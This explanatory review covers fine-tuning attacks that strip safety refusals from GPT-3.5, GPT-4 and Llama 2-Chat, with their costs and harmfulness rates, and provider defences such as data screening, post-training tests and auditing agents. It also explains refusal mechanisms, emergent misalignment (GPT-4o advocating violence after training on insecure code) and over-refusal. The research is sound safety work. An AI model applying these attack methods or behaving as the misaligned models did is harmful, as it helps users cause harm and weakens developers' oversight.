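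The 94.9 per cent figure probably overstates how widely the change spread. The test prompts came from the same pool as the training prompts, and AdvBench contains many near-repetitions, so the model may have been trained on prompts very similar to those in the test. The test had only 59 prompts, so each one changes the figure by 1.7 percentage points. A researcher graded the answers without being told which model had written them, and counted an answer as harmful even if it included some discouragement.

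The team also wrote 16 harder prompts, on subjects such as theft, hate and malware. The retrained GPT-4 answered 10 of them directly. It answered the other 6 after further prompting, which had no effect on the original model. The sample is small and deliberately difficult, but it is probably a better guide than the earlier prompts to how the model would treat unfamiliar requests.

GPT-4 lost little of its general ability. Its score fell from 82.0 to 81.3 per cent on MMLU, from 53.3 to 51.4 on a set of human examination questions, from 37 to 35 on school mathematics, and from 85.1 to 82.1 on a test of common-sense reasoning. Its score for how informative its answers were rose from 98.5 to 99.6. The original GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 69.0 on MMLU, well below the fine-tuned GPT-4. The training examples came from a much weaker model, but GPT-4 learned to comply from them without dropping to that model's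 level of knowledge, so an attacker can use a weak model without refusals to remove them from a stronger one.

### Checking the bill

Zhan and colleagues put the total cost of the attack at under $245, but the token prices they list don't lead to that total. They give $0.080 per thousand tokens for training GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimate that GPT-4 costs 30 times as much, which they write as $0.24. Thirty times $0.080 is $2.40. OpenAI listed the price as $0.008 in its launch post, and 30 times that is $0.24, so the $0.080 looks like a misplaced zero.

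The training set contained 87,743 tokens. Assuming three passes through it, the bill comes to

$$87{,}743 \times 3 = 263{,}229 \text{ tokens}$$

$$\frac{263{,}229}{1{,}000} \times \$0.008 \approx \$2.11, \qquad \frac{263{,}229}{1{,}000} \times \$0.24 \approx \$63.17$$

These amounts match the $2.10 and $63.18 in the paper to within a cent. The other steps cost an estimated $180, of which $135 was for writing prompts and most of the rest was for checking answers. The total is about $243, so the published figure of under $245 is correct.

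The $63 training cost is an estimate. OpenAI had no public price for GPT-4 fine-tuning, so the researchers assumed it would cost 30 times as much as fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same ratio as for ordinary use of the two models.

This total isn't directly comparable with Qi's 20 cents, so the gap doesn't mean that GPT-4 was a thousand times harder to attack. Qi's figure covers only OpenAI's charge for training on ten examples that the team took from an existing collection. Zhan's covers 340 examples and the labour of producing them, and the comparable training charge for GPT-3.5 Turbo was about $2.

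### Why Pelrine's GPT-3.5 starts so much higher

In December 2023, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues) reported attacks on both models. Most of the team worked at FAR AI, a research organisation. They used all 520 AdvBench instructions and scored the answers with a GPT-4 judge modelled on Qi's.

Pelrine and colleagues measured an average score of 4.33 and a harmfulness rate of 63.7 per cent for the original GPT-3.5, while Qi and colleagues measured 1.13 and 1.8 per cent. These results are not directly comparable, because Pelrine and colleagues followed each question in their main test with the opening words of a harmful answer, which encouraged the model to continue. They also ran the test with the questions alone and reported those results in an appendix. The table gives both sets, with average scores first and harmfulness rates in brackets.

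| Model and training data | Question plus opening words | Question alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original | 4.33 (63.7%) | 1.67 (12.7%) |
| GPT-3.5, 10 harmful examples | 4.84 (89.6%) | 3.77 (59.4%) |
| GPT-3.5, 100 harmful examples | 4.85 (91.9%) | 4.50 (76.7%) |
| GPT-4, original | 1.07 (0.8%) | 1.01 (0.0%) |
| GPT-4, 100 harmless examples | 4.36 (71.2%) | 2.83 (37.3%) |

With the questions alone, the original GPT-3.5's rate falls to 12.7 per cent. This drop accounts for most of the disagreement. The remaining gap of about 11 points probably comes from the different questions and small differences in how the two teams set up their judges. The right-hand column is the one to compare with Qi's results. There, ten harmful examples raised the rate from 12.7 to 59.4 per cent, which supports the same conclusion with a somewhat smaller effect.

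Even before fine-tuning, the opening words alone overcame many of GPT-3.5's refusals, so fine-tuning had fewer left to remove in the main test. The same words had almost no effect on GPT-4 until it was fine-tuned.

OpenAI's filter rejected both harmful training sets when the team submitted them for GPT-4, but it accepted sets that contained nothing harmful. One of these sets, with 1,000 examples, barely changed the model, while 100 examples of another kind raised the harmfulness rate from 0.8 to 71.2 per cent in the main test. The highest rate the team reached with harmless data was 80.8 per cent, but that model's rate was only 3.5 per cent when the testers asked the questions without the added opening words.

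Pelrine and colleagues also state that as few as 15 harmful examples can compromise GPT-4, and contrast this with Zhan's 340, but the two numbers refer to different attacks. The 15 examples taught GPT-4 to speak badly of Hillary Clinton. Out of 20 questions about her, the number answered negatively rose from 1 to 6 with 15 examples, and to all 20 with 30 examples. That is a serious problem for anyone relying on a chatbot for political information, but it isn't evidence that 15 examples would make GPT-4 help with a crime.

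In another test, fine-tuning GPT-4 on ten questions with correct answers trained it to give out email addresses. It produced correct addresses for 10 of 20 AI researchers outside the training set. Eight of the ten were easy to guess from the person's name and employer, so only two clearly involved private information that the model had stored.

### Screening the training data

The most direct defence is to keep harmful examples out of the training set, and OpenAI was already screening customers' files when Qi's team began. Its system flagged none of the team's 100 harmful examples. The researchers then ran the same examples through three public moderation tools, checking instructions and answers separately. OpenAI's public tool flagged 17 per cent of the instructions and 21 per cent of the answers. Perspective flagged 4 and 17 per cent, and Detoxify 6 and 27 per cent.

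Perspective and Detoxify detect abusive language, and a calm explanation of how to commit fraud contains none, which may explain the low figures. A GPT-4 judge using the usage policy and a scoring guide gave all 100 examples the worst score. OpenAI had said at launch that its screening also used GPT-4, so it apparently could recognise these examples but had set its system to intervene less often. Qi and colleagues also suggest this, writing that the deployed system may be "much more conservative".

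A company has reason to be cautious about rejecting files, because a customer building a tool for content moderators or a poison helpline may have legitimate examples that look dangerous. Screening also requires the company to inspect data that customers may consider private or commercially valuable.

OpenAI tightened its screening over the following weeks. Qi's team told the company about its results before publishing them in October, and expected that some new safeguards might follow. After Zhan's team also disclosed its findings, OpenAI introduced mitigations and began filtering some harmful prompts. Zhan and colleagues' own training set still passed the filter when they published in November. When Pelrine and colleagues tried the same set in December, the filter for GPT-4 blocked it, along with two sets that other researchers had used to extract email addresses from GPT-3.5 and an older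 model.

The filter was stricter for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. Pelrine's team trained GPT-3.5 on the harmful datasets that OpenAI rejected for GPT-4. In December, an attacker could therefore still remove GPT-3.5's refusals this way, but needed another method for GPT-4.

### Adding refusals to the customer's data

A hosting company can also add harmful requests with safe answers to every file a customer submits, so that the fine-tuning job trains the model to refuse such requests.

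Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on their 100 harmful examples mixed with safety examples that another group had released. Without any safety examples, the harmfulness rate was 91.8 per cent. Adding 10 reduced it to 72.1 per cent and adding 50 to 26.4 per cent, but adding 100 reduced it only slightly further, to 23.0 per cent. Even with as many safety examples as harmful ones, the model gave the worst kind of answer to 76 of the 330 instructions, compared with 6 before the attack.

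The researchers expected OpenAI's original refusals to be stronger than those taught by the added examples, because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning from human feedback and the added examples used only instruction tuning. They did not measure how the extra refusals affected the model's usefulness. Honest customers might get more false refusals, as happened with Llama 2-Chat. The hosting company would also have to choose how many safety examples to add without knowing how many harmful ones its filter had missed.

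### Testing and monitoring the finished model

Instead of screening the training data, a company can test each retrained model on a set of harmful questions and withhold any model that answers too many. A test using Qi's 330 instructions would easily have caught the team's own ten-example model. Testing can also catch models whose refusals a customer has weakened by accident, which Qi's team found can happen with ordinary, harmless training data. However, Qi and colleagues showed that an attacker who expects screening or testing can evade either.

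Later researchers have tried to make audits harder to fool. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) introduced an auditing agent, an AI system that investigates fine-tuning jobs for signs of an attack. The agent detected 56.2 per cent of adversarial jobs at a setting where it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of legitimate ones, and it caught some attacks that had passed both content screening and standard safety tests. It had more trouble with legitimate training that slightly weakened a model's refusals.

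Attacks are likely to be rare among a company's fine-tuning jobs, so even with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, most of the jobs the agent flagged would probably be legitimate. Suppose that a service receives 10,000 jobs and 10 of them are attacks. The agent would catch five or six attacks, miss four or five, and raise about 100 false alarms, so about 95 per cent of the flagged jobs would be legitimate. Employees could review that many jobs by hand, but rejecting them all would turn away many honest customers.

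OpenAI can still monitor requests and answers after a customer starts using a fine-tuned model. Its *Safety checks* says that the company runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models and that an organisation with repeated violations can lose its access. The company currently focuses on suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. It may delay an answer for further checks, cancel the answer if it fails them, or block the user.

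Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) used Qi's results to argue that hosted fine-tuning brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. But developers of closed models can still do more after an attack becomes public. OpenAI changed its filter within weeks for everyone who used the service, and Meta could not have done the same for downloaded copies of Llama 2.

### Hosted fine-tuning in 2025 and 2026

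By 2025, large providers were combining several of these checks. In March 2025 documentation for its Azure cloud service, Microsoft describes a system that automatically checks the training data and fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. Microsoft then tells the customer which categories caused the failure, such as violence or self-harm, and doesn't charge for the job. If the data passes, Microsoft tests the retrained model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

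OpenAI also blocks some models after training because they fail its safety tests. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a customer complained that this had happened to a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini. The training data consisted of questions about data analysis and plans for answering them. An earlier model had passed after training on one of the same files with the same settings. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem, and advised waiting a day or two before trying again. This is one customer's account, but it illustrates how the tests can block what appears to be legitimate work.

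OpenAI has since begun to close its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the service could no longer start training jobs from 7 May 2026. On 2 July, OpenAI also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027. The notice gives no reason for the closure, so it can't be attributed to the attacks of 2023.

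The customers who remain can retrain only a few older models. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide to training on example answers, lists three sizes of GPT-4.1. *Reinforcement fine-tuning* covers a second method, in which the customer supplies a program to score the model's answers instead of giving it good answers to copy. OpenAI offers this method only for o4-mini, a small reasoning model. OpenAI plans to shut down o4-mini and the smallest GPT-4.1 on 23 October 2026, along with the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Customers can keep using other fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

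Other companies still sell fine-tuning. Microsoft announced on its Foundry blog that it has extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers (davevoutila, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026). The software company Tessl (2026) reports on its blog that businesses can still fine-tune Google's Gemini models through Google's Vertex AI platform and Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock.

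## Why so little training is enough, and why harmless data can also weaken refusals

When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten harmful examples, they put all ten in one batch. Training updates the weights once per batch, so each pass through the data made one update:

$$\frac{10 \text{ examples}}{10 \text{ examples per batch}} \times 5 \text{ passes} = 5 \text{ updates}$$

Those five updates raised the model's harmfulness rate from 0.3 to 50 per cent, although Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make it safe, by Yang and colleagues' count. The contrast is a little less surprising than it looks, because a single update can adjust all 7 billion weights. But ten examples cannot have taught the model how to answer 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. It must already have been able to answer most of them, and Qi's team inferred that safety training had made only "relatively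 surface-level changes".

### What a model knows and when it answers

The leading explanation is that safety training affects which requests a model answers much more than it affects what the model knows. The knowledge, including knowledge of dangerous subjects, comes from pretraining. Yang and colleagues point to LIMA, a 2023 study which found that 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions. If so few examples can bring out abilities that a model already has, it is less surprising that ten or a hundred can bring out answers that safety training has suppressed.

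The attacked models' scores on general tests barely changed, which fits this explanation. But this is weak support, because the tests cover school subjects and common sense, and a model could in principle lose its knowledge of explosives and still do well on them.

The effect also spread to topics that Yang's team left out of the training data, such as illegal activity, and this is better evidence. In another test, the team kept the number of examples at 100 and varied how many forbidden categories they came from. An automatic harmfulness score rose only from 0.0138 with two categories to 0.0153 with ten. If Llama 2-Chat had learned a separate rule for each topic, it should have kept refusing on topics missing from the data. It seems instead to have had a general tendency to refuse, which fine-tuning weakened across topics. The categories do overlap (fraud is usually illegal), so the test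 topics were not entirely new to the model.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) examined what fine-tuning does inside a model. The researchers built small models whose abilities they knew exactly, including one that could count how often a particular letter appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count a different letter, using strings in which the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could get the right answer by keeping its old count and adding the difference.

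Across these experiments, fine-tuning rarely changed the original ability. It usually added a small adjustment on top, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons restored the original ability, as did a few more training updates. The team warned that people training a model for an unrelated task could remove a safety wrapper by accident.

Counting letters is a very different task from refusing to help with a crime, but the team also found supporting evidence in language models trained on simple stories. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review, lists several studies that favour the wrapper view but notes that fine-tuning can sometimes add new abilities. A few examples can't bring out dangerous knowledge that a model lacks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes models with 6.9 billion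 weights whose developers had limited such knowledge during pretraining, and which still resisted malicious fine-tuning after 10,000 updates.

### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) give a more specific version of this explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which has the same lead author as the 2023 attack. They argue that safety training mostly affects how an answer begins. On the 330 test instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A version of Gemma, Google's family of models with released weights, began 96.7 per cent with "I am unable".

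The researchers first gave pretrained models, which had no safety training, the opening of a refusal and let them continue. Without that opening, the pretrained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma had harmfulness rates of 68.6 and 85.4 per cent. When the answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1 and 1.0 per cent. Both models had already learned in pretraining that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training could therefore produce safe answers just by making those first words more likely.

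To check whether it had done so, the team compared each chat model with its pretrained version, one token at a time, along the same harmful answers. At position *k* they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here *x* is the harmful request, *y*<sub>&lt;*k*</sub> is the part of the harmful answer before position *k*, and *v* runs over every possible next token. The result is zero if the two models make the same predictions and grows as they diverge. For both Llama and Gemma, it was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer has begun, the chat model continues it much as the pretrained model would. Llama-2-7B-Chat completed a harmful answer harmfully 42.1 per cent of the time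 when given its first five tokens, and 57.0 per cent of the time when given 40.

Ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example refusals do not start with half a harmful answer and then change course. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the model's own answers. Once nearly all of those start with a refusal, there are almost no harmful openings to penalize.

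This also helps explain why the attack is so quick. The fine-tuning penalty for a target token is −log *p*. If *z* is the raw score that the model converts into the probability *p*, then

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

Suppose the chat model gives the first word of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001 and a word in the middle of it 0.9. Training pushes up the first word's score with a force of 0.999 and the later word's with a force of 0.1. Most of the push therefore goes to the opening words, where safety training has most of its effect. Qi and colleagues observed this pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two updates, 76.4 after four and 87.9 after six.

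They then tested whether the opening words were the cause. When they limited how far fine-tuning could change the first five tokens, the same kind of attack produced harmful answers to only 4.6 per cent of requests, compared with 88.9 per cent without the limit. But another of their experiments suggests that the opening words are only part of the cause. They trained a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal even after a harmful start, and it completed fewer than 5 per cent of the harmful answers they had begun for it. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its refusals, though less thoroughly in several tests.

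Later work suggests that this shallowness comes from the usual training methods. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a different training schedule suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer almost three times as strongly as a standard method did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found signs of harmfulness in models' internal activity even while the models continued a harmful answer. These signs grew clearer as the answer went on, although they showed up mainly at special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn.

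### Refusal inside the network

Each layer of a language model passes a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers call a particular pattern in these numbers a direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with released weights, the largest with 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction that largely controlled refusal. Erasing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

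A rank-1 change to the weights, the most restricted kind that LoRA allows, had the same effect as erasing the direction. This helps explain why LoRA was enough to remove refusals from the 70-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat. A very simple change can therefore remove refusals, though the fine-tuning runs of 2023 may have made a different one.

The single direction also doesn't account for all refusals. The smallest Llama 2-Chat, with the direction erased, complied with 79.9 per cent of a set of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6 per cent when given Meta's standard safety instructions. Some other part of the model was probably still responding to those instructions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes the idea of a single direction. It calculates a separate direction for each set of test prompts, and treats the effects of adding or erasing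 a direction as signs that the direction is relevant to refusal, without claiming that refusal depends on it.

Studies of the weights also point to small, local changes. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) cites a study in which removing 3 per cent of a targeted set of weights could undo safety training. The paper also found that an earlier explanation, which credited the reduction in toxic text to a few components of the network, was incomplete, and it cautions against overly neat explanations.

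Safety training changes a model only slightly, but it still teaches the model to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) compared Llama 2 and Llama 3 with their chat versions and found that safety training made activations for the two kinds of request form more separate groups. Fine-tuning attacks may leave that distinction in place and break only its link to refusal, but these experiments did not test that.

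### Harmless training data

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on datasets not designed as attacks. Alpaca is a collection of general instructions and answers from Stanford, and Dolly is a similar one from the software company Databricks. For Llama 2, they added LLaVA-Instruct, which consists of conversations about pictures, and connected the model to a component that processes images. Each model went through the data once. The table gives harmfulness rates before and after fine-tuning, with the deliberate attacks for comparison.

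| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5%, then 31.8% | 0.3%, then 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5%, then 23.9% | 0.6%, then 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | – | 0%, then 18.8% |
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8%, then 88.8% | 0.3%, then 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8%, then 91.8% | 0.3%, then 80.0% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. After training on Alpaca, Llama gave the worst kind of answer to about 53 of the 330 instructions, compared with one before. Its harmfulness rate rose by 15.8 percentage points, about a fifth of the rise from training on 100 harmful examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose by 26.3 points, a little under a third of its rise from the harmful examples.

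Harmless data weakened refusals much less efficiently than harmful data. About 114 updates on Dolly's roughly 14,600 examples, in Qi's batches of 128, raised Llama's harmfulness rate by 11.5 points, while five updates on ten harmful examples raised it by 49.7. The comparison is not exact because the settings for the harmless data were gentler, but the gap is large enough that an attacker would prefer a harmless dataset such as Alpaca only if a filter blocked anything worse. The smaller loss of safety matters to people who fine-tune the model with no wish to attack it. Qi's team found that this loss was usually greater with higher learning rates and smaller batches than the official guidelines recommend.

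Data that looks harmless may also contain some harmful examples. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) examined the training data of LLaVA-v1.5, a model made by fine-tuning the chat model Vicuna to discuss images. An automatic classifier flagged 247 examples as unsafe, including sexual material and insults to religious groups. On a set of 200 unsafe questions, the smaller version of Vicuna answered 9.5 per cent, and the LLaVA model built on it answered 26.5 per cent. When Zong and colleagues removed the flagged examples and trained the model again, it still answered 22.5 per cent. Most of the increase therefore remained, although the classifier had probably missed some harmful examples.

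Harmless data weakens refusals more in some models than in others. In 2024, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and a Gemma model of similar size on three narrow, useful tasks. Llama's share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent to 23.4 after training on summarising conversations, 15.4 after writing database queries, and only 3.3 after school mathematics. Gemma's share started at 1.8 per cent and stayed below 3 on all three tasks, but training on 100 harmful examples raised it to 81.6. Safety training had mostly affected the first few tokens of answers in both models, so that alone cannot explain why harmless data weakened Llama's refusals but barely affected Gemma's.

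### How much the scores vary

Most of these figures come from one or a few training runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council tested how much the results depend on chance. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance events such as the order of the training examples. They saved the model after each of five passes through the data and tested each saved version on 440 unsafe requests.

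Fine-tuning made the models substantially more compliant in every case, but by different amounts. After four passes through Dolly, two Llama models trained in the same way but with different seeds complied with 73 and 82 per cent of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests. Scores also varied when the team retested the same model with some randomness in its answers, and they varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. When the team asked a fine-tuned Llama for an insult aimed at Asian students, the model reproached the user in one test and wrote something xenophobic in another.

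The finding that harmful answers increase after fine-tuning is therefore more reliable than the exact size of the increase. In Qi's 2023 results, the gap between 12.1 per cent for Dolly and 16.1 per cent for Alpaca could be chance, but a rise from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent is much harder to explain that way. It is also unsettled whether more passes through the data do more damage. Qi's team found that extra passes did not necessarily increase harmfulness, while Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness either increased or stayed at its raised level.

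The Canadian study may not have started with instruction-tuned models. It describes both models as instruction-tuned, but it links to download pages for models whose instruction-tuned versions have "Instruct" in their names. If the team used the plain versions, the models had less safety training to lose, and the results are weaker evidence about commercial chat models.

Fraser's team also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on both datasets, and its harmfulness score fell. OpenAI's training log contained a reference to a safety evaluation, and the team concluded that the company had added safeguards to its service. This is a marked change from GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. But OpenAI does not disclose how the safeguards work, so outsiders cannot tell whether the training itself had become less damaging or OpenAI was correcting the damage.

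### Forgetting and the conflict with helpfulness

Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why harmless data might weaken refusals. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Alpaca and Dolly contain general requests with answers, and the versions Qi's team used leave out safety questions, so they have no examples that reinforce refusing. The other is a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Training that rewards an answer to every request may make the model more likely to answer harmful ones too.

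Forgetting alone doesn't fully explain why fine-tuning weakens refusals. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* points out that pretrained language models are fairly resistant to forgetting. They keep most of their knowledge through fine-tuning but lose refusals. Under the wrapper account, safety training is a small, late adjustment, so it should be easier to disturb than knowledge built up over trillions of tokens.

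Fraser's team tested whether retraining alone could cause the loss. They kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with the Llama model's own. Training on these did far less damage, and one pass through the Dolly questions even made the model slightly safer. The damage must therefore come mainly from the content or format of the new answers, as we would expect if the cause were forgetting. The result also fits the findings about opening words, because a model's own answers begin in ways it already finds likely, so training on them should change its first tokens very little.

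Mixing safety examples into Alpaca only partly preserved GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Qi and colleagues found that with 250 examples, the model's harmfulness rate after training was 21.8 per cent, compared with 31.8 without them. The rate was 19.7 per cent with 500 examples and 22.1 with 1,000, still about four times the original model's 5.5. This counts only slightly against forgetting as the whole explanation, because the added examples were not the ones OpenAI had used.

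The conflict account predicts that fine-tuning will also reduce false refusals, and Zong's team found that it did. The smaller Vicuna answered 74 per cent of 250 safe questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to shoot a photo, and the LLaVA model built on it answered 91.2 per cent. Fine-tuning had made the model less likely to refuse any question, safe or unsafe. A model that had forgotten how to refuse would show the same pattern, so this test cannot distinguish between the two accounts, and both may be partly right.

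Neither explains why refusals weakened more on some subjects than on others. Harmless training consistently weakened Llama 2's and GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals most on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Qi's team suggested that the companies' safety examples, or the pretraining text, might have covered these subjects unevenly. If so, refusal depends on the subject as well as on a general tendency to refuse.

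### Emergent misalignment

A model that has lost its refusals helps users who ask for something harmful. In 2025 a group led by Jan Betley found that fine-tuning could also make a model give harmful answers to ordinary questions. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the group trained GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a way to make quick money and advocating eradicating humanity. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment.

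Other researchers have since produced the effect with wrong advice in many fields, and even with examples that are each harmless, such as statements of aesthetic taste. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. As with the refusal attacks, narrow training data had a broad effect. A filter for crime or hate speech might miss such data, because faulty code and bad investment tips contain neither.

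Researchers disagree about the cause. According to Domingues and colleagues, some think fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned "persona" already present in the model. Others point to the intentions that the training data implies (someone who writes insecure code without a warning may mean harm), or to features of the training process. The evidence for each explanation comes from different models and datasets, so nobody has yet compared them fairly. The starting model seems to matter. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

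Many of the published rates also come from fewer than about fifty questions and depend on which model grades the answers. Domingues's team therefore fine-tuned each of eight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, then tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. Models with almost the same overall rate could behave badly in different ways. For 12 of the datasets, the team also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no increase in misalignment.

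The controls may not contradict Qi's finding that harmless data weakens refusals, because the two teams measured different things. The control figure summarises eight behaviours, including flattery and made-up facts, so a loss of refusals could be hard to see in it. The teams also used different models and training methods. The new benchmark's results suggest that bad answers, more than fine-tuning on a narrow subject, cause emergent misalignment. But its team trained each model only once on each dataset, so Fraser's warning about random seeds applies to these results too.

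### What accidental loss means for an honest business

A business that fine-tunes a chat model usually checks whether the model has improved at the intended job. In Qi's 2024 experiment with conversation summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat's summary-quality score rose from 25.5 to 51.7 while its refusals weakened. A company that tracked only that score would have considered the project a success.

Qi and colleagues give the example of an education company that fine-tunes a model to tutor schoolchildren. The teaching material is harmless, so the company has no obvious reason to think that training on it has weakened the model's refusals. A pupil who asks about self-harm or drugs may then get an answer that the original model would have withheld. If the company relied on Meta's safety tests, it would be using results from the model before fine-tuning. Fraser's team believes that most well-meaning developers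 in this position don't know that the refusals have weakened.

Legal responsibility is also unclear. Qi's team notes that if the original model would not have given the answer, fine-tuning may break the causal link between the original developer and the harm. They doubt that current law would hold anyone liable. They advise businesses to invest as much in a fine-tuned model's safety as the developer invested in the original's, which few tutoring companies could afford.

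A safety test before and after fine-tuning would cost much less and would catch a large loss of safety. The business would need to run the test more than once, at the settings its customers will use, because a single run can give a good result by chance. It would also need to repeat the test whenever it retrained the model, since the random seed alone can change the result.

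## The argument that testing a model as shipped says little

A company that fine-tunes a model can at least test the version it plans to use. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, or a regulator deciding whether to allow it, has to consider versions that nobody has made yet. Several of the researchers who ran the 2023 attacks wrote in their papers that plans for testing models before release had neglected this difference.

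### What the critics wrote

Addressing regulators, Qi and colleagues wrote that discussion so far had mostly concerned a world in which "frontier models", the most capable of the day, are "unmodifiable by adversaries". They said this might be true of GPT-4, but GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama 2 were now easy to modify, which made the effort put into refusals "largely moot without a fine-tuning time intervention". They cited the outline by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley as an example of a plan that would have to deal with this.

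Their own evidence didn't support all of this claim. They had attacked only the smallest Llama 2-Chat model, and the evidence about the largest came from Lermen and colleagues. The exception for GPT-4 lasted about a month, until Zhan's team removed its refusals too. The senators' outline also didn't specify what the tests should cover, so a regulator could have met the objection by requiring tests on fine-tuned versions.

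Gade and colleagues at Palisade concluded that safety training "cannot be considered an effective defense against language model misuse" once developers release the weights. They wanted developers to assess the risks of many kinds of fine-tuning, not only the kind that removes refusals, before deciding whether to release a model. Lermen and colleagues, also at Palisade, made a similar recommendation and noted that Meta had described its safety training and red teaming in detail without discussing an attacker who retrains the model.

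The team that ran the 70-billion-weight experiment had gone further when it first announced the result. It asked Meta to reconsider its policy of publishing powerful models, arguing that developers must restrict access to a model if they can't limit what it does. The team acknowledged that published weights make some safety research possible, but expected future releases to do more harm than good.

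In January 2024 Qi and the same six co-authors restated their case for policymakers in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a Stanford policy brief (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024). They argued that closed models which customers can fine-tune are "much closer" to open ones in risk. They were answering OpenAI's argument that models like GPT-3.5 are not high-risk if the provider excludes high-risk uses in its guidelines, periodically assesses the potential for misuse and takes reasonable precautions. One of those precautions is training the model to refuse harmful requests, and a customer could remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model for 20 cents.

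The brief compares open and closed models in increasingly strong terms, from "closer" to "similar" to "the same risks". Only "closer" is well supported, given how quickly OpenAI tightened its filter. Henderson and colleagues concede that closed models may prove easier to defend, with some loss of privacy for customers.

### The argument in four steps

None of these researchers set the argument out formally. The following is a reconstruction of what their statements have in common:

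1. A safety test before release measures the model in the form in which its developer ships it.
2. After the release, other people can cheaply make altered versions.
3. The property that the test measured does not survive the alteration.
4. The test result therefore sets no upper limit on the harm that the release makes possible.

A formula, also a reconstruction, makes the fourth step easier to check. As in the fine-tuning objective, θ is the model's weights as shipped and Δθ is a change to them. Let *c*(Δθ) be the cost of making that change, *b* an attacker's budget, and *H* the harm that people could do with a given version. The release risk at budget *b* is the harm from the worst version that the budget can buy:

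$$R_b(\theta) = \max_{\Delta\theta \,:\; c(\Delta\theta) \le b} H(\theta + \Delta\theta)$$

With a budget of zero, the only version within reach is the original, so *R*₀ is simply *H*(θ). As-shipped evaluation tries to estimate this quantity. A larger budget adds versions to the set and takes none away, so

$$R_b(\theta) \ge R_0(\theta) \quad \text{for every } b \ge 0$$

An as-shipped test therefore gives a lower bound on the release risk, but a developer needs an upper bound to show that a release is safe. A bad result is still informative, because a model that is dangerous as shipped will be at least as dangerous after other people have modified it. However, the test doesn't measure how far the risk rises as *b* grows, which depends on how much someone can change the model with a small sum.

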